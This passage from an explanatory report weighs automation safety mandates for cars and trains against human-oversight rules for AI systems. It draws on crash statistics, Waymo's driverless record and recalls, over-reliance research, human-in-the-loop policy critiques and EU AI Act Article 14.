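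In that interview, Homendy said planners, designers, engineers and regulators shared responsibility for crashes, and complained that promoters of driverless cars had used the number to suggest that their cars would fix the problem. She did not offer a better number. NASA's *True or False? 94% of Traffic Crashes Are Due to Human Error* (2023), the notice for a lecture she gave the following year, added that automated systems are also subject to human error, since people design them.

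Homendy was right about how people had misused the figure, but her objection does not weaken the case for automation mandates. She favors a "safe system" approach, which means expecting people to make mistakes and trying to keep those mistakes from killing anyone. The NTSB had used much the same reasoning to press for PTC.

In a February 2026 report on impaired driving, NHTSA estimates that alcohol is a causal factor in 94 percent of crashes involving a driver over the usual legal limit. This figure is unrelated to the 94 percent in the 2015 memo.

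### Would a machine have done better?

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) used the same crash survey to estimate how many crashes self-driving cars would prevent. They imagined that every vehicle drove itself, never malfunctioned and had perfect sensors, but took the same risks as people do. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) gives the result:

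| Crashes that such cars would avoid | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|
| Those due only to errors of sensing and perceiving | 23 percent |
| Those involving a driver incapacitated by alcohol, drugs, illness or sleep | 10 percent |
| Total | 33 percent |

The other two-thirds involved things such as misjudging a gap in traffic, following too closely or swerving badly. Better perception alone would not prevent them. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had trouble identifying her at first, and even after it did, it failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car.

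Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a group of self-driving companies and researchers, objected that the estimate ignored that automated cars can obey the law. According to Fudzilla, the group argued that the total would rise from 33 to 72 percent if the cars also avoided crashes caused by speeding and traffic violations. IIHS partly agreed, writing that self-driving cars could prevent many more crashes if their designers put safety ahead of passengers' wishes. Bad planning or decisions contributed to about 40 percent of the crashes it studied. Much of the gap between the two figures therefore depends on how fast and how cautiously companies program the cars to drive.

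Both figures were calculated from crashes that human drivers had. They don't include new kinds of crash that automated cars might cause, and IIHS made its estimate before large driverless fleets had crash records.

An operator's error is therefore not enough to justify a mandate. The automation must also act correctly where the operator did not, and the harm it causes in the far more numerous cases where the operator would have been fine must not outweigh the harm it prevents. Even then, another remedy might prevent the same accidents at lower cost. PTC would have slowed the Amtrak train that derailed at DuPont, Washington, but better training or some other protection at the curve might also have prevented the accident. Because several remedies can each prevent the same accident, the percentages of accidents they could prevent can add up to far more than 100. If automation could prevent a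 third of crashes, better roads, stricter limits on working hours and better training might still be able to prevent more than two-thirds.

Stability control had better evidence because NHTSA compared crashes of cars with and without it. That comparison measures the system's effect, including any harm it does in the crashes studied, without anyone having to decide who was at fault.

### Five explanations for why mandates pass

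The Chatsworth collision of September 2008 sped up a positive train control (PTC) bill that already had support. The House and the Senate had both passed bills with a deadline for installing PTC, the Congressional Research Service recorded that month. Many people still credit disasters for the mandates, and a speaker at a 2018 U.S. Senate hearing said that the collision "led Congress to mandate PTC." Stability control is evidence against disasters as a general explanation, because Congress acted in response to years of scattered rollover deaths and gave NHTSA about four years to write the rule.

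Measured benefit explains the stability control mandate well but not the PTC mandate, which the FRA expected to cost about $20 for each dollar of safety benefit. A favorable estimate also does not guarantee a mandate. Regulators dropped the truck speed limiter proposal even though they expected its benefits at 65 mph to at least match its cost.

It also helps if companies already sell the technology. Carmakers were installing both stability control and AEB before any US rule required them. Safety ratings gave them a further reason to improve AEB. IIHS introduced a pedestrian test in 2019 and later added night-time tests. In 2024 it replaced its original test of braking for other vehicles with a higher-speed one that includes a motorcycle and a semitrailer, and it says manufacturers have responded.

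Congress ordered impaired-driver detection before any suitable sensor was on the market, which counts against this explanation. Industry experts have told NHTSA that no such technology is reliable enough to mandate.

Stability control seems to fit the pattern of low cost to users, since it added an average of $58 to the price of a vehicle. PTC is again the exception, since railroads and commuter lines spent at least $15 billion on it. But the train engineers whose control it limits did not pay for it, and few of them want to pass a red signal. Truck speed limiters, by contrast, were cheap, but drivers paid by the mile stood to lose income. Operators may therefore care more about what a machine prevents them from doing than about its price, although a single failed rule is weak evidence for this.

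Congress ordered all five of the US mandates in the table before they were issued, while the truck speed limiter began with petitions to the agencies. An order from Congress is the best predictor in this comparison, but it explains the least because it doesn't show why Congress acted. An order also does not always produce a rule, as impaired-driver detection shows.

The cases suggest that a disaster or a determined campaign can lead Congress to require technology that hardly exists, but that the requirement takes effect on time only if the technology is ready. NHTSA issued the stability control rule two years early, when most of the systems on sale already met the standard. PTC took five years longer than Congress first allowed. NHTSA now wants two more years for AEB because, according to its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, it is trying to set "more stringent performance requirements" than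 current systems meet.

This pattern comes from a handful of cases, most of which ended in a mandate. A fair test would also include proposals that failed before reaching a regulator.

### Bainbridge's ironies

All these mandates leave a person at the controls, and the automation may change how well that person does the job. The classic account of this problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, which is mainly about industrial plants, where computers were taking over routine control.

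She argues that the designer considers the operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which are likely to include the hardest ones, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Operators need practice to take over from a machine, and automation takes that practice away. Bainbridge describes experienced plant operators who could move a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while beginners made it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has only watched the process for months may perform like a beginner. Operators also usually have to step in when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

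The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of what is happening. People who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over quickly from a computer doesn't have that time.

People also struggle to monitor automation. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer makes the decisions because it is faster and more accurate than a person, the person cannot check them as they happen.

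She also worried that the automated plants of her day depended on skills their operators had learned before automation, and that later generations would lack those skills. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the same point about people who supervise AI agents and may never learn to do the work themselves. Bainbridge proposed regular periods of manual control or simulator practice. She thought the most reliable systems might need the most training, because operators would so rarely have to step in. US railroad rules contain a version of these remedies for engineers whose trains run automatically.

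But Bainbridge also wrote that if a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic, whatever it costs. If an automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she argued, nobody should build the plant. A skid or an imminent crash also leaves a driver only seconds to respond, so her paper supports stability control and AEB more than it counts against them.

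Drivers with these systems also still drive, and engineers with PTC still run their trains, so both keep practicing. Her argument applies more directly to TCAS, because a pilot may have to fly one of its maneuvers only once in a decade. However, PTC can lead crews to neglect a task it does not perform, as the FRA warned in its 2026 advisory on restricted speed.

### Experiments on over-reliance

Later research supports the claim that people stop checking a machine that is usually right. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes work by Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse than people without one. Those with the aid missed about 55 percent of the events it failed to flag and followed nearly all of its wrong instructions.

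Despite such error rates, people may still miss fewer hazards overall with the aid than without it. Suppose a person alone misses 3 percent of hazards, while a person with an aid misses 55 percent of those the aid fails to flag. If the aid fails to flag 1 percent of hazards, the two together miss about half a percent of all hazards. They do worse than the person alone only if the aid misses more than about 5.5 percent. Rear-end crashes can therefore fall by half even if AEB makes some drivers less attentive.

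People can also trust a machine too little. The same review cites research by Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human when both make the same mistake. A few false activations could therefore lead drivers to switch off a system that is safer than they are.

It is less certain whether people lose skills, and some of the most direct evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of examinations done without it in the three months after. The study was not randomized, so a change in the patients could explain some of the fall.

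A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations and recorded how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimeters or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | 36.3 percent |
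| Experienced | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | 27.2 percent |

Once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination, the less experienced doctors, who had done better with the AI, were about as good at the end as at the beginning. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with anything from a 24 percent fall in the odds of finding a growth to a 12 percent rise. That makes a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 31 percent unlikely, but a smaller loss is still possible. The two studies counted different kinds of growth, and three of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was gone.

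The clearest warnings on the road concern systems that steer and brake continuously while the driver watches. In March 2026 the NTSB found that over-reliance had contributed to two fatal 2024 crashes, in Texas and Pennsylvania, involving Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system. Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stopped vehicles, killing three people, according to Spotlight PA (2026). Homendy said that drivers using such systems were much more likely than others to look at their phones or the car's screen, and called the systems conveniences rather than safety improvements. No law requires BlueCruise, which, unlike AEB, relies on the driver to watch a machine that almost always works, the job Bainbridge thought people did worst.

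## Whether these laws support removing humans from control of cars and AI systems

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) takes over for a second or two when a crash is imminent and leaves the rest of the driving to a person. A driverless car does the whole job, including choosing lanes and obeying police officers. The 94 percent figure for human error cannot justify handing over the whole job. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, estimates that about a quarter of all crashes are rear-end crashes. AEB prevents about half of those, or roughly one crash in eight. A company that removes the driver has to show that its cars also do better than people in other situations and that they don't create new dangers.

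### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas:

| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82 percent |
| Any injury, one vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48 percent |
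| Any injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93 percent |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82 percent |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95 percent |

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that NHTSA requires and publishes, so outsiders can check them. Waymo calculates the human crash rate by dividing police-reported crashes in the same counties by the miles people drove there, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense parts of a city. It also raises its count of human injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82.

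The serious-injury figure rests on only three Waymo crashes. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be from about 85 to 99 percent. Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to compare deaths. The comparison also cannot adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people are on board to get hurt. Empty trips probably explain little of the difference, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off airbags fell just as much.

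IIHS found a smaller but still large benefit. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports on automated cars' crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent of them to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same places and years.

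Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). In Austin it was 4 percent higher, but the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90 percent reduction in San Francisco, but that figure covers only injury crashes and uses the weighting for dense areas, which may make the human record look worse.

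Waymo's cars are very probably safer than the average human driver on the city streets where they operate. That conclusion does not extend to other companies, which don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. It also does not extend to freeways, where 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen.

### Closed lanes and police signals

Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways six times in April 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On May 18, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software, and began returning to freeways on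 June 25.

The update did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 on November 6, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets.

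The company also issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a problem Waymo had already fixed with new software. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and the only remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents. In May it had recalled 3,791 vehicles that might slow down but not stop for floodwater on fast roads, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*.

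Crash comparisons leave out incidents without a collision, even those that could easily have killed a construction worker. AEB also leaves closed lanes and police signals to the driver. Because Waymo's cars share software, one mistake can recur across the fleet, whereas a person who misreads a row of cones does so in only one car. But shared software also lets Waymo correct or withdraw all its cars within days.

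Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complained in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting human drivers' safety record. This is a fair objection to banning driverless cars after a single accident, but a weak one to California's later freeway ban, which still allowed city rides and responded to a fault that had returned after a recall.

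### Should the law forbid human driving?

In *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017), the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argue that selling driverless cars is unethical while they are more dangerous than human drivers, but that human driving should be illegal once the cars are safer. A person at the wheel would then be the moral equivalent of a drunk robot, they argue, since nobody would allow a machine that drove so much worse than the alternative. Appealing to personal freedom does not fully answer this argument, because it is about the risk to other people rather than to the driver.

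Comparing Waymo with the average human driver may be unfair to sober drivers, because the average includes drunk ones, but Waymo's advantage is too large for this to matter much. If drunk driving accounted for 30 percent of the serious crashes in Waymo's comparison, as it does of US traffic deaths, sober drivers would have had about 41 serious crashes, and Waymo's three would still be 93 percent fewer.

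A stronger objection is that the law does not normally ban an activity just because a safer alternative exists. It bans drunk driving because the risk is unacceptably high, and sober driving could remain acceptable even if machines drove more safely. Sparrow and Howard's comparison assumes that the acceptable level of risk should fall whenever technology improves. Many people would accept that if it meant adding a cheap safety device, but it is much harder to accept if it means giving up driving.

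In *Automated cars meet human drivers* (2020), Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argue that society should look for ways to make human driving more like robotic driving, for example with technology that controls speed. Emergency braking, speed limiters and alcohol sensors all do this while leaving a person to drive. As they make human driving safer, a ban on it would improve safety less.

A ban would also require driverless cars that work wherever people need to drive. Waymo operates in 15 metropolitan areas, its crash record covers no driving in appreciable snowfall, and its driverless cars currently do not use freeways.

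### Cars without a brake pedal

US regulators are making it easier to sell cars that people cannot drive, without restricting cars that have manual controls. On June 26, 2026, NHTSA proposed to drop the requirement for a hand- or foot-operated brake control in vehicles that only an automated system will ever drive. In its announcement, NHTSA said that automated cars with manual controls would still have to meet all existing requirements. Both kinds of car would have to meet the same stopping-distance standards.

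The law firm Covington (2026) notes that those standards test whether the brakes can stop the car, but not whether the computer applies them at the right time, which NHTSA calls "an independent question." In an ordinary car, that timing depends mainly on a licensed driver. The AEB standard tests it only for vehicles ahead and pedestrians, but a driverless car also has to brake for a flagger, a flooded road or a police officer's raised hand.

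NHTSA has not yet set a general safety standard for driving software. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require the agency to write one and would allow companies to remove manual controls. In June 2026 the US delegation supported a United Nations regulation on automated driving, but the regulation has no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA adopts it through its own rulemaking.

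### When a human reviewer makes decisions worse

For AI decisions, lawmakers have often done the opposite and required more human control. Human-in-the-loop rules require a person to approve, supervise or be able to stop an automated decision. Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. They may follow a wrong recommendation or overrule a correct one.

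Green also argues that promising human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and can shift blame onto the worker who approved the result. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would be able to review the case before the agency could go ahead.

*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, describes a related mistake, in which lawmakers add a person to make up for something a machine does badly without considering how the two will work together. The paper draws on older regulated industries, including railroads and nuclear power, to argue that the law should regulate the person and machine as one system. US train-control rules partly do this by requiring designers to give the engineer active tasks and advance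 warning when the engineer must act.

An invented example shows how a reviewer can do harm. Suppose a reviewer catches 30 percent of a machine's errors but also wrongly overrules 3 percent of its correct decisions:

| Machine's error rate | Error rate after human review |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | 16.4 percent |
| 5 percent | 6.4 percent |
| 1 percent | 3.7 percent |

A human reviewer who improves the decisions of an inaccurate machine makes those of an accurate one worse. When the machine is right 99 percent of the time, the reviewer has few errors to catch and many correct decisions to overrule by mistake.

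*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined 106 experiments and found a similar pattern. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The pair tended to do better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent.

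Selin Everett and colleagues tested 70 clinicians on written medical cases in *From Tool to Teammate* (2025). Those using conventional resources scored 75 percent. Those working with an AI system scored 85 percent if they saw its opinion first and 82 percent if they gave their own first. The AI alone scored 90 percent, but its lead over the clinicians who used it was not statistically significant. The experiment is good evidence that AI can help doctors, but only weak evidence that the AI does better without them.

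Written cases also favor the machine, because someone has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to include. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) reports a study of 1,298 members of the British public. The AI models identified a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time when given the full written cases. People who used the same models to work through the cases did so less than 35 percent of the time, no better than people without the models. A hospital could not fix this by removing the person using the model, since the patient has to describe the symptoms.

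### The case for human review and the EU's rule

People may have information the machine lacks, or may notice when its method does not fit the case. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which began in the mid-2010s, shows the risk of removing people from decisions. It used a simple calculation, not modern AI, to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. The calculation spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every two weeks while unemployed.

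Government staff had previously done more to check such mismatches, but under the scheme recipients had to disprove the debts. The government wrongly demanded more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people. Similar to Green's point, human review would have helped only if the reviewers had the time and authority to reject the calculation.

The invented table above also treats all errors as equal. A reviewer who causes several small mistakes could still be worthwhile if they prevent one disaster. Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out reasons other than accuracy to involve a person, such as providing accountability and protecting the dignity of those affected. Someone who loses a benefit may reasonably want an official to hear their side, even if the official is no more accurate than the software.

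Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes many medical systems and systems that decide who qualifies for public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
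- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The article does not generally require a person to approve every decision. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

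Article 14 avoids some of the mistakes that Green criticizes, because it identifies over-reliance as a danger and requires more than a signature. But telling reviewers about over-reliance does not ensure that they will resist it, and the article does not set a minimum share of errors they must catch. The US standards for stability control and AEB do set results that a car must achieve in a test.

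### Testing the analogy

The laws that require machines to intervene share several features that made automatic control easier to justify. Three kinds of AI use have these features to different degrees. The last column covers software agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as changing a company's code.

| Feature | Medical AI | Benefits decision | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow hazard | In some devices | Partly | Rarely |
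| A known safe action | Sometimes | For people already receiving benefits | Sometimes |
| Performance tests | Yes, for specific uses | Partly | Partly |
| Large outcome data | For a few uses | Incomplete | Rarely public |
| A human who keeps the rest of the task | Usually | Depends on the agency | Often not |

Emergency braking deals with one narrow hazard, an imminent crash. The closest medical equivalent may be an insulin pump that stops delivering insulin when a patient's blood sugar falls too low. In a 2013 trial of 247 patients, Richard Bergenstal and colleagues found that this feature reduced the combined depth and duration of night-time low blood sugar by about 38 percent. General diagnosis involves a much broader range of hazards. An eligibility decision is narrow when it applies a fixed income limit, but not when an official has to judge whether someone is fit to work. A software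 agent can delete files, leak data or misunderstand its instructions, and the hazards change with every task.

A train usually becomes safer when it stops, which gives positive train control a known safe action. The insulin pump also has one, but only for a limited time. An AI that reads scans has no such action, because a missed cancer can kill and a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary biopsy. A benefits agency can keep paying an existing recipient while someone checks the case, but a new applicant with no income has no existing payments to rely on. Pausing a software agent before it deletes a database is safe. Stopping it halfway through moving the data may break the system, so a stop button also needs a way to undo the work.

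A driver may have one second to prevent a crash, but most benefits decisions can wait a day, and an AI agent can often wait for permission before taking an irreversible step. The strongest reason for automatic braking, that nobody can react fast enough, does not apply when a person has time to review the decision.

Regulators can test medical AI on past scans whose correct diagnosis doctors now know. A benefits agency can test whether software applies an income rule correctly, but a disputed judgment about disability may have no agreed answer to test against. Developers can test software agents on sample tasks, but success on those does not guarantee success on a different task with different tools.

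Crash records from millions of cars gave regulators extensive data on how well stability control worked. Breast cancer screening also has large-scale data, from a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women that Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025. Radiologists who read mammograms with help from AI found 29 percent more cancers than standard screening did, with 44 percent less reading work. They still read the scans, so the trial supports using AI to help radiologists but doesn't test whether it could replace them.

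Benefits agencies keep large records, but they may learn of a wrongful denial only if the applicant appeals. Companies keep detailed logs of what their AI agents do, but outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate without knowing how many tasks the agents attempted. IIHS had the same difficulty with driverless cars from companies other than Waymo.

Finally, most of the mandates leave the rest of the task to a human. A driver with AEB still drives, and a doctor who uses AI to check a scan still examines the patient. Depending on how the agency organizes the work, a benefits official may keep investigating cases or may only approve the computer's results. But companies often use software agents to do the whole task. The remaining supervisor then has to judge work they did not follow, like the plant operators Bainbridge described, without the practice a driver gets on every trip.
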